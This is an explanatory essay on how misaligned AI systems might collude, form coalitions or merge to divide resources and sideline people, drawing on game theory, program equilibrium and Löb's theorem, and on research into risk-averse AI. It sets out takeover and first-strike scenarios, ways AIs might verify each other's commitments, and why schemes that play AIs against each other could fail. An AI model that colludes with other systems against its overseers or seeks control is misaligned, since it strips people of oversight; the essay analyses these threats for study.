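# How misaligned AI systems might divide the world among themselves and crowd out human influence

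## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of its early literature concerns one very powerful system that escapes human control. Some writers consider several such systems, each with its own goals and none with the goals people would choose. They ask whether those systems might do better by making deals with one another than by working with people. In such a deal, each system would take a share of the world's resources and influence, and people would get whatever the systems left them, which could be nothing.

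No AI systems have divided the world in this way. So far, the idea exists only in a line of argument that began on a mailing list in 2008 and in some written scenarios. In experiments and incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents (systems that use tools and take many steps on their own to complete a task) worked together against their developers' intentions, but on a far smaller scale than the argument envisages.

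### The basic concepts

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. For example, a coding system trained to get rid of failing tests might learn to delete the tests instead of fixing the code, which is a harmless form of misalignment. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* challenges the common premise that a powerful misaligned system would act against people (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The worry about a coalition of misaligned AIs depends on some version of that premise.

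The AIs in these arguments are usually superintelligences, systems far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A world is multipolar if several AI systems or groups hold comparable power and none dominates, as when five companies run systems that are about equally capable. The opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* defines as a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A world government would be a singleton, and so would an AI that had seized power over everyone else.

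Theorists usually model such systems by giving each one a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what the agent wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the standard version in *Superintelligence* (2014). For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a system values a world only by the number of paperclips in it. Given a choice between 400 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 1,000, it would take the chance, because half of 1,000 is 500. Real AI systems may contain nothing this tidy, and Bostrom treats the scheme as an ideal that a designer might try to approximate.

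Suppose the paperclip system competes for 100 tons of steel with a second system that cares only about staples. Every ton that one gains, the other loses. This is a constant-sum game, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and two players in such a game have nothing to bargain about. Now suppose that people hold 60 of the tons and the two systems hold 20 each. The total is still 100, but the systems can each go from 20 tons to 50 by taking the people's steel and splitting it evenly. If they do, they have formed a coalition, a set of parties that act together and share what they gain, even though the paperclip system still doesn't care about staples.

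The temptation to cheat one another might stop misaligned AI systems from working together. This temptation is usually modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five. Whatever the other suspect does, informing shortens one's own sentence, from one year to none or from ten to five. So two self-interested suspects both inform, and each serves five years instead of the one they would have served if both had stayed silent. A plan to play AI systems off against each other puts people in the position of the police, who benefit when both suspects inform. People would reward any system that reports another's plotting, and hope that each system prefers the reward to the plot.

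The suspects would escape the trap if they could trust each other's promises, which requires verification and enforcement. Verification is finding out whether another party intends to keep an agreement or has kept it. Enforcement is penalizing violations or making them impossible. Bostrom illustrates both with two nuclear rivals who would each be better off if both disarmed. They need inspectors to watch the old weapons being destroyed and check that nobody builds new ones. The inspectors cost money and may steal secrets, and each side may still fear that the other has hidden a few bombs. Sometimes detecting a violation is enough, because the wronged party can leave the treaty. It is not enough if the cheater would gain so much that the other side's response no longer matters. Then the rivals face a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both fails because one side would later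 gain by breaking it and nothing would stop it.

### The hope that AIs will check one another

The question matters because many people expect a world with several powerful AIs to be safer than one with a single powerful AI, often by analogy with politics. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technology. The book predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *Contemplating artificial intelligence* (2026), likewise hopes for AIs diverse enough to "check on each other and hold each other accountable". *The Polarity Problem*, a draft academic paper, also suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity because people are less likely to lose their power.

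In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the blogger Beren (2026) describes the possible advantages of a world with many AIs. One badly made system need not be fatal, and developers could learn from its faults when building the next. A company that came second in the race would lose little more than some market share, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety. The other AIs could also contain a rogue system, much as a society contains its criminals, provided that attack is not much easier than defense and a high enough proportion of the AIs are aligned.

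That last proviso separates two hopes that are easy to confuse. The first is that most AIs will want what people want, just as Beren's comparison with criminals assumes a mostly law-abiding population. A coalition among the few that do not would then be a law enforcement problem, though perhaps a hard one. The second hope is for a world in which nobody has managed to align any AI, and people protect themselves by playing the systems off against each other. The standard objection to that plan is that the AIs might form a coalition. This is usually called collusion, which means cooperation between AI systems that serves them or their task at the expense of the people they work for.

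Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, published a book-length case against building superintelligence in 2025. Its online supplement includes a page on this plan, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, which compares it to a few children nominally governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths begin in feuding factions, which suits the children. The children also own a chest of treasure, which they use to reward anyone who informs on a plotter. The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest.

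The analogy assumes that AIs will resemble sociopaths, who wouldn't care about the children, and that is part of what is in dispute. But the point about the chest does not depend on this assumption. A reward for informing works only while the people who offer it can still withhold it. Bayesian Investor adds that the AIs might cooperate freely among themselves, with real checks and balances, and still act as an unchecked government toward people, a possibility that the constitutional analogy tends to obscure.

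### How the idea developed

In July 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, whether AIs would trade with one another or merge (Dai 2008, *trade or merge?*). He began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of those costs but adds others, because the managers and staff of a large firm have interests of their own. Dai thought that two AIs would face the same choice and find merging much more attractive, since they could hand everything to a jointly built successor with no private interests. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton that pursued a weighted average of its members' goals.

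Dai's post is about transaction costs and involves no conspiracy. Dai did not discuss what would happen to people, but the average includes only the AIs' utility functions and leaves out people's.

Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes. They interested him because some people might see them as a way of keeping AI under control, and because they might come about whether or not anybody intended them. He warned that the result would not necessarily be attractive or lasting. In a passage headed "Unification by treaty", he listed what the powers of such a world could gain from an agreement, such as an end to wars and arms races, and then what might prevent one. Compliance could be hard to monitor, because better tools for inspection would arrive together with better tools for concealment. The parties might also fail to agree on shares, just as two people who could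 make a dollar together will make nothing if each insists on sixty cents. On balance, he thought it possible that a treaty would turn a multipolar world into a singleton almost at once.

That discussion is more hopeful than the later warnings. Bostrom's imagined treaty could guarantee everyone a standard of living and protect both digital and biological minds from abuse. An agreement among powerful AIs, or among states that command them, is bad for people only if no one negotiating it represents people's interests.

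*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) returned to the subject and considered what it meant for people. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humanity's future among far more capable machines to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live comfortably so long as the locals obey laws that protect property. Hanson reasoned that people could prosper too if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that they applied to people. Dai objected that AIs able to merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws they applied to people. Dai also concluded that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not, so this kind of safety is a handicap if the ability to merge is a competitive advantage.

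The most often quoted version comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In item 34, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity, and predicts that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He calls this a natural and obvious equilibrium, meaning a state that no party has reason to leave. In item 35, he applies the idea to a safety scheme in which people use one AI to check another's designs. The checker secretly wants paperclips, and the designer secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and the checker, which can verify the commitment, approves them.

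Item 34 is a single sentence, and the only reason Yudkowsky gives is that people cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. A reader who does not already agree is unlikely to find the equilibrium obvious. The claim is also narrower than people sometimes assume, because Yudkowsky says the trick in item 35 is beyond human-level intelligences. It is a prediction about systems that can analyze one another's reasoning in depth.

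Thane Ruthenis offered a plainer version in the 2023 post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (listed in Raemon and Dakara, *Multipolar Scenarios*, AI Alignment Forum). Rival powers have often allied against a weaker party without reading each other's code. Ruthenis attributes this to their ability to negotiate with each other much faster than the weaker party can negotiate with either. The idea that AIs might merge has also persisted. In September 2026, Beren suggested in a post labeled "wildly speculative" that easy communication and coordination may fuse many AIs into one "supermind".

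The argument in Dai's 2008 post depends only on AIs being able to cooperate easily with one another. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis later added the claim that people cannot join in on the same terms. Someone could believe that AIs will cooperate easily and still doubt that people must lose by it, because the AIs might keep some arrangement with people for their own reasons.

### Division, takeover and drift

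Discussions of losing control to AI often conflate three events. All three reduce human influence (how much the future would change if people wanted something different), but they come about in different ways.

In a takeover by a single AI, one system gets so far ahead that it can control everyone, including the other AIs. Whether this can happen depends on how large the lead is and how quickly it grows. Beren's rule of thumb is that the leader's capability must double in much less time than its lead over its nearest rival. A system with a three-month lead gains little from it if its capability takes a year to double. If its capability doubled every week, it would in theory grow about 8,000-fold in those three months.

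An agreed division doesn't require such a lead. It becomes attractive when the AIs are closely matched and a fight would be risky for each of them. Whether or not they discuss the division openly, each AI needs some confidence that the others will keep to their shares, which is why so much of the literature is about verification and enforcement.

Drift can happen without a winner, an agreement or a plan by any AI system. Each company and government might hand a few more decisions to its AI systems because its competitors have done so, until people's wishes make little difference to what happens. Beren describes one force behind such a change, which is that AIs that devote some effort to helping people may lose out to AIs that devote none.

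Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. Hidden messages between two AI agents, for example, are relevant to whether an agreed division is possible, but hardly at all to drift. A precaution against one outcome can also make another more likely, or have no effect on it. Keeping several laboratories level makes a takeover by one AI less likely, but it also produces the closely matched systems that might have most to gain from a deal. Barring AIs from unsupervised contact would make a deal harder but would not prevent drift. One outcome could also lead to another. Drift could leave AI systems in charge of so much that a division became worth negotiating, and a division that ended in a merger would leave the world with a singleton even though no system had ever been strong enough to take over alone.

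## Why would AI systems with different goals gain by sharing?

The paperclip and staple systems could gain by joining forces because people held most of the steel. But each system wants every ton for itself, so the two would later become competitors. If two AIs each have plans for the whole universe, it isn't obvious that they have anything to share.

Commenters debated this question in 2022, in response to a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler for keeping AI systems from colluding. One argued that two such AIs are in pure conflict because they need the same matter and energy, and that they will stay allies only until one can safely get rid of the other. Others replied that both AIs would rather flip a coin for the universe than see neither get it.

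### Different goals and opposite goals

The two AIs value outcomes differently. Each pair in the table lists the paperclip AI's payoff first and the staple AI's second.

| Who gets the universe | Pure conflict | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|
| The paperclip AI | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| The staple AI | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In pure conflict, losing the universe to its rival is as bad for each AI as winning it would be good. A fair coin flip for the universe is then worth half of 1 plus half of −1, which is 0, the same as if neither AI won, so neither has any reason to help the other against people. With separate goals, losing to the rival is worth 0 instead of −1, so the coin flip is worth 0.5 to each AI. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance at the universe would be better for each AI than neither winning, which is still worth 0.

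The pure-conflict payoffs apply to two AIs with exactly opposite goals, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible, but not to an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. A universe full of staples has no paperclips in it, but the paperclip AI does hardly any better if people stay in charge. A designer might try to build AIs with opposite goals so that they could never ally. The commenters disagreed about whether this would be easy or would require far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods give.

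The commenter who saw pure conflict had a better argument, though. The last row, where both AIs lose, will almost never happen, because in the long run one of them wins. Without that row, the payoffs for separate goals add up to 1 whichever AI wins, so the game is constant-sum. Two AIs with unrelated goals can therefore gain by cooperating while people can still switch them both off, but they lose that reason to cooperate once people are powerless.

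One could also count people as a third player. Then there is always a winner, and the total across all three is constant. Two of the three can still gain at the expense of the other, as the two systems did with the steel. But we no longer have an automatic reason to expect those two to be the AIs, because one AI and people could just as well join forces against the other AI. Predicting that the AIs will choose each other requires a further premise about what each side can offer or how far each can trust the other.

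### What fighting costs

Two AIs may gain by sharing, even when people no longer matter, because fighting uses up resources. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to AI a standard model of war that goes back to the political scientist James Fearon. In this model, each side can fight for the whole prize or settle for part of it. Because war uses up some of the prize, there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

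Suppose two evenly matched AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 units to each on average. Any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than war.

Gatlen gives a starker example in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that ends, in one version, with a deal between an American AI and a weaker Chinese one. Gatlen supposes that if the two fought, the American AI would win 40% of the time, the Chinese AI would win 10% of the time, and both would be destroyed the other 50%. They could double their chances of surviving by holding a lottery that the American AI wins with 80% probability and the Chinese AI with 20%. The weaker AI would get a chance of surviving because it could still do a lot of damage, for example by persuading China to bomb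 American data centers or by convincing the world to shut both systems down. Gatlen doubts that the lottery would work, since something has to make sure that the loser is deleted.

Making a deal instead of fighting saves the stronger side less as the gap in strength grows. For this reason, Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people, comparing them to a person who steps on an anthill. Likewise, an AI that could crush another AI with almost no losses would save almost nothing by making a deal.

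Goldstein's explanations for why wars happen anyway also apply to AIs. The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each AI in the 100-unit example believed it had a 70% chance, each would expect 56 units from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them 56. The balance of power may also be shifting, which creates a commitment problem. Suppose the two AIs are equal today, but one will be strong enough next year to insist on 90 units, whatever it promises now. The other does better to fight today for an expected 40 than to wait for 10.

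Goldstein's paper is about war between AI and people, and he thinks both problems would be severe in that case because AI capabilities are hard for people to measure and can increase suddenly. It is an open question whether the problems would be milder between two AIs. But any two parties who could hurt each other gain by avoiding a fight, so AIs have a reason to settle with people as well as with other AIs.

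AIs may also gain by trading if their goals require different resources. Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips, another wants to calculate digits of pi, and together they control 100 tons of steel and 100 data centers. Splitting both resources evenly would give each AI only half of what it can use, whereas each would get all of it if the first took the steel and the second took the data centers. In reality, their needs would probably overlap more. Energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so the AIs would still compete for those.

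### When would an AI join?

A simple rule brings these considerations together. The example is illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the numbers in it. An AI can join another AI in a move against people, or it can refuse and take what people offer. Let p be the chance that the coalition wins, s the share of the world's resources that the AI would then receive, and q the chance that its partner keeps the deal. Let h be the share that people offer and r the chance that they keep their promise. Assume that a failed attempt or a betrayal leaves the AI with nothing, and that it values resources in proportion to their amount. Then it joins if

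p × s × q > h × r.

Suppose the coalition has a 60% chance of winning and would split everything evenly, while people offer 15% of the world's resources and are certain to deliver. Then p = 0.6, s = 0.5, h = 0.15 and r = 1. The left side is 0.3 × q, so the AI joins only if q is greater than 0.5. If people raise their offer to 25%, q must exceed 0.83. If they offer 15% but have only a 50% chance of delivering, q need only exceed 0.25. Halving people's credibility therefore lowers the threshold for joining as much as halving their offer would.

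The value of r depends on both people's honesty and their ability to keep their promise. If the other AI attacks without help and wins, people can't keep even a sincere promise. An AI that expects the rest of a coalition to win half the time without it should therefore put r at 0.5 at most. This makes large coalitions dangerous, because each new member gives the AIs that haven't joined less reason to count on people's offer.

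Large coalitions are also vulnerable because each member's share is small. With 20 equal members, each gets 5%, even if the coalition is certain to win and its members are certain to honor the deal. People could outbid the coalition for any one member by offering 6%. They couldn't offer 6% to all 20, since that would total 120%, but they would only need to win over enough members to leave the rest too weak to succeed. The coalition could respond by giving larger shares to the members it cannot do without.

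The assumption that an AI gains nothing from a failed plot is also debatable. If developers responded to the failure only by retraining the AI, and it expected some of its goals to survive, it would have less to lose by joining than the rule implies.

### Diminishing returns and risk aversion

So far we have assumed that the AI values the second half of the world as much as the first. Most people don't value money that way. A first million changes someone's life much more than a tenth, which economists call diminishing returns. Most people would therefore rather have one million for certain than a one-in-ten chance of ten million, and economists call this preference for safer options risk aversion. An agent that cares only about the average amount it will receive is risk-neutral.

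Suppose the value of resources to the AI grows with their square root. If the whole world is worth 1 to it, half is worth about 0.71 and 15% about 0.39. In the first offer, with q = 0.5, joining and refusing both bring the AI 15% of the world on average. But joining gives it a 30% chance of half the world, which has an expected value of about 0.21, while refusing gives it a certain 15%, worth about 0.39. Half the world isn't valuable enough to the AI to make up for the 70% chance of getting nothing. The table gives the value that q must exceed for the AI to join, still with p = 0.6 and s = 0.5.

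| People's offer (h) | Chance they pay (r) | Value proportional to resources | Value grows with square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.83 | Never joins |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

To outbid a perfectly trustworthy partner, people who are sure to keep their promise would have to offer 30% of the world to a risk-neutral AI, but only 18% to the square-root AI.

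In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have much stronger diminishing returns than this. They begin with a risk-neutral AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying, and it might not believe the offer. They then consider an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance at the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, it would prefer a promise of about $394 to attempting a takeover. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. An AI with a ten-thousandth of that risk aversion would want about $3.94 million, still tiny next to half the universe.

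The two probabilities matter more here than the sums. If the AI put the chance of payment at 49%, no sum would be large enough, because even a promise of infinite wealth would be worth only 0.49 to it. An AI like this values half the world and a few thousand dollars almost equally, so the shares barely affect whether it joins. It joins when p × q is greater than r. With p = 0.6 and people certain to pay, it never joins. If people have only an even chance of paying, it joins once q passes 0.83. Risk aversion therefore helps people a great deal if they reliably pay, and much less otherwise. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning, and they hope instead to make deals with weaker AIs earlier on.

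If people can buy an AI's cooperation for little money, so can others. Another AI could buy its help for a few hundred dollars if the buyer seemed more likely to pay than people did. An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. In Forethought's example, an AI can choose between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating. An AI that is too risk-averse chooses to steal.

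Current AI systems seem to be moving away from risk aversion. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of winning 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount, which they varied. A risk-averse model will accept a sure amount well below the gamble's average winnings of 10. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at about 9.3, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as perfectly risk-neutral in their method. Many of the 2026 models made every choice by calculating averages, whatever the prize. The exceptions were Claude Opus 5, which was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5, which often refused to choose at all.

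Choosing between bets over tokens is very different from choosing between loyalty and rebellion. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even-odds bets, and they warn that the answers may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. A model that maximizes tokens in a game may not want resources for itself. Still, if the habit did carry over, people would have to offer AI systems a lot to make deals with them.

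Training can also make models more risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in front of them. The target was the same utility curve that Thornley and MacAskill use as their example. An agent with that curve prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The trained models were competitive with models trained directly on the test questions. On two of the four, character training also worked much better than the alternatives when the questions took an unfamiliar form, with the models making the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the alternatives.

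However, the largest model became so cautious that it turned down good bets, and all four models came to prefer sooner rewards more strongly. The test options that Dhoot and colleagues label "cooperate" and "rebel" are also just gambles over money. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can shape a model's attitude to such gambles, but weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do with a real chance to rebel.

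### Would they strike first, or inform on each other?

Some writers expect misaligned AIs to all fight one another. If each one wants the entire universe, every other AI is a mortal threat, including the next version of itself. Two allies that both know this might each try to strike first. Here are illustrative payoffs, with AI A's first in each pair.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 45, 45 | 10, 55 |
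| A strikes | 55, 10 | 20, 20 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both strike and end up with 20 each.

But the payoff of 55 depends on the winner keeping what it wins. While people are still strong, a fight between two AIs would probably alert them. If people then shut down the surviving AI half the time, a successful first strike would be worth 27.5, less than the 45 from waiting. Each AI would then do better to wait, so long as it expected the other to wait too. This protection disappears once people are beaten, and both AIs can foresee that. The objection is therefore a good reason to put q well below 1 unless the AIs have some way to check or bind each other, but it doesn't show that sharing is impossible.

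New competitors might also force an AI to attack early. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs. Each has a 1% chance of overcoming people if it attacks today, and then a one-in-ten chance of beating the other AIs, so its overall chance is 0.1%. If waiting a year doubles the 1% to 2% while the number of AIs rises to 15, its overall chance rises to about 0.13%, and it should wait. If the number rises to 30 instead, its overall chance falls to about 0.07%, and it should attack now, although it will almost certainly fail. In a world like that, repeated failed attacks would give people plenty of warning. Pooling their strength would help the AIs only if it raised their chance of success proportionally more than it raised the number of AIs sharing the gains.

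The other AIs might also join forces against whichever one is closest to winning, which would help humans. This is most plausible if defeating humans would give the winner a decisive advantage over every other AI. An agreement to divide the gains is meant to remove that threat, so this possibility also depends on q.

An AI could also inform on its partner, which would earn it a reward from people and remove a competitor. Whether that is attractive depends on the size of the reward. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis imagines a tribe that offers to help one of two colonial powers against the other. The offer is fair, but the two powers have a larger relationship, and each can get more by trading concessions with the other than the tribe could offer. Ruthenis compares this to offering an AI two extra paperclips while it is negotiating over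 the galaxy. The comparison is fair for small rewards. But the colonial powers in the story meet constantly, and anyone trying to set AIs against each other would try to prevent such contact.

The reward for helping people would also have to grow at certain moments. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that misaligned AIs who help people build an aligned superintelligence are giving up their last chance to take control of the universe. They expect the AIs to look especially hard for ways to collude just before that superintelligence is built. A risk-neutral AI would have strong reason to do so. An AI with strongly diminishing returns might accept losing the chance if it trusted people to keep rewarding it afterward.

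### Would the first AI stop all the others?

There may never be several AIs in a position to share. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first powerful AI would want to disable every possible rival as soon as it could. It succeeds if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second AI's lag behind it plus the time needed to prepare a defense.

If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defense about 3, the first AI will almost certainly be ready in time. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense 3, the chance that a single AI ends up in control falls to about 0.3%. If both AIs take equally long to become powerful, the length of that period makes no difference because it delays them both.

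Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward expecting quick attacks. An attacker on a computer network needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed, although the advantage may move to the defender when both sides can search thoroughly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the first AI knows it is first and that a successful attack disables its target for good. Their model leaves out bargaining. If an attack would take a lot of resources or might fail, the first AI could prefer a deal, for the reasons Goldstein gives in his work on war. If it would take few resources and was certain to succeed, the first AI would have no reason to share.

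This would not help people, who would then face one AI with no rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AIs to one, and they use an example to explain why. If one AI in ten shares human values, a single ruling AI has a 10% chance of sharing them, while a large population of AIs would almost certainly include some that do.

Much therefore depends on how far rivals lag behind the leader. Gatlen expects the lag to be short in the United States, because rival companies can study the leader's released models and hire its staff, and because the biggest have enough political influence to stop the government from backing one company alone. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months would mean an enormous gap in ability. Both could be right about the length of the lag, since its effect also depends on how quickly an attack can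 be prepared. Three months would leave time for a defense if preparation took a year, but not if it took a week.

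## How could AI systems check that a partner will keep its word?

Two AIs could both gain from a deal and still turn it down because neither trusts the other. The rule for joining a coalition represented trust as q, the chance that the partner keeps the deal. Companies raise q by signing enforceable contracts, but no court would enforce a plot against people. To judge its partner, an AI might instead read the partner's code, reason that the two of them think alike, or look at how the partner has behaved before.

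### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma each send a computer program to answer the police, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Staying silent is called "cooperating" with the other suspect, and informing is called "defecting". According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), Howard introduced this idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz developed it further in 2004. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither suspect could get a shorter sentence by sending a different program while the other's program stays the same.

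*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a proposal by Tennenholtz in which both suspects send the same program, which stays silent if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise informs. If both suspects send it, both stay silent and each serves one year. If one suspect sends a different program in the hope of going free, the other's program informs, and the suspect who switched serves five years by informing or ten by staying silent. So neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and don't trust each other. This works because each program's choice depends on what the other program is, whereas in the ordinary game a suspect can change their choice without affecting the other's.

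The arrangement breaks easily. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that adding a comment to the code, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the two programs defect. AIs from different companies would therefore have to agree on every character of the program. They would also have to agree on its terms. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. If two AIs would each get 40 units from a war, they could settle on a 50–50 split, a 58–42 split or many others. They could also end up at war, because an AI facing a program that always attacks gains nothing by sending a peaceful one.

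### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would base its choice on what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others worked on such programs at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in 2013 and published them in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The programs search for mathematical proofs about each other.

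*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that searches every proof up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it. For example, it defects against an opponent that always defects, because there is no proof to find.

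When two of these programs meet, both cooperate. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Both searches for a proof succeed despite this circularity because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of statement C, then C is true", then it can prove C itself. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of C, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make C true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove C. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

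The theorem is surprising, but the argument for it is short. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then C is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, by checking the proof.
2. Combining that with S itself gives a proof of C.
3. If there is a proof of C, then C is true. That was the starting assumption.
4. So if S is provable, C is true. But this is exactly what S means, so we have just proved S.
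5. Since S is provable, C follows.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version for programs with limited search, and Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check that two of the proof-seeking programs cooperate whenever the search limit is high enough.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when the proof-seeking program meets a more trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code turns it into the other. They used this symmetry to show that the two must make opposite choices. No opponent can exploit the proof-seeking program, so it must be the one that defects. An AI that assumed good faith until it had proof of bad faith could therefore be exploited by one that demanded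 proof of good faith first.

Outside of toy examples, AI systems may not be able to prove that a partner will keep its word. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls verifying an arbitrary program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

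### Can one neural network read another?

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, but the most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. An AI with a perfect copy of another's weights might still be unable to tell whether the other would keep a promise. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) draws the same contrast between code, which others can inspect and test, and opaque weights.

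Superintelligences might be much better than people at interpreting neural networks. Yudkowsky's story of the paperclip and staple systems depends on a similar ability, since the checker has to verify the designer's commitment. But the networks they would have to interpret would be far more complicated than today's, and a network's owner might have deliberately made it hard to understand. Any methods the superintelligences relied on might also help people inspect these systems.

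An AI could instead run a copy of its partner through thousands of simulated deals and see whether it ever cheats, but the partner might recognize the tests. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this problem by supposing that each player can secretly replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that the possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if the programs couldn't see each other at all, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Testing allows this kind of substitution because a program can behave well in every tested situation and cheat in an untested one. The most important betrayal to test for would come after people had lost control, and it would be hard to build a simulation of that situation that would convince a superintelligence.

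A partner could also hand over the weights of an honest system while a different system makes the decisions. Digital signatures don't solve this. AI agents signed messages to one another during a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but a signature only establishes who sent a message, not what the sender will do.

The AIs could write a simple program that both understand and put it in charge of the deal, so that they don't have to read each other's weights. They would still have to make sure that neither AI can bypass the program. They would face the same difficulty if they merged by building a joint successor.

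Complete transparency may not be necessary, though. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma among eight simple programs, each given only partial information about which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 80% and the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When the required confidence was 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. When the required confidence was 100%, full cooperation required complete information.

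These thresholds shouldn't be applied to real AIs. The programs knew their opponent was one of eight, none of which was designed to pass for another. A real AI could face any of countless possible partners, and a dishonest partner would try to look honest. The more useful finding is that greater transparency generally led to more cooperation, which gives developers a reason to limit what their AI systems can learn about one another.

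### Experiments with readable strategies

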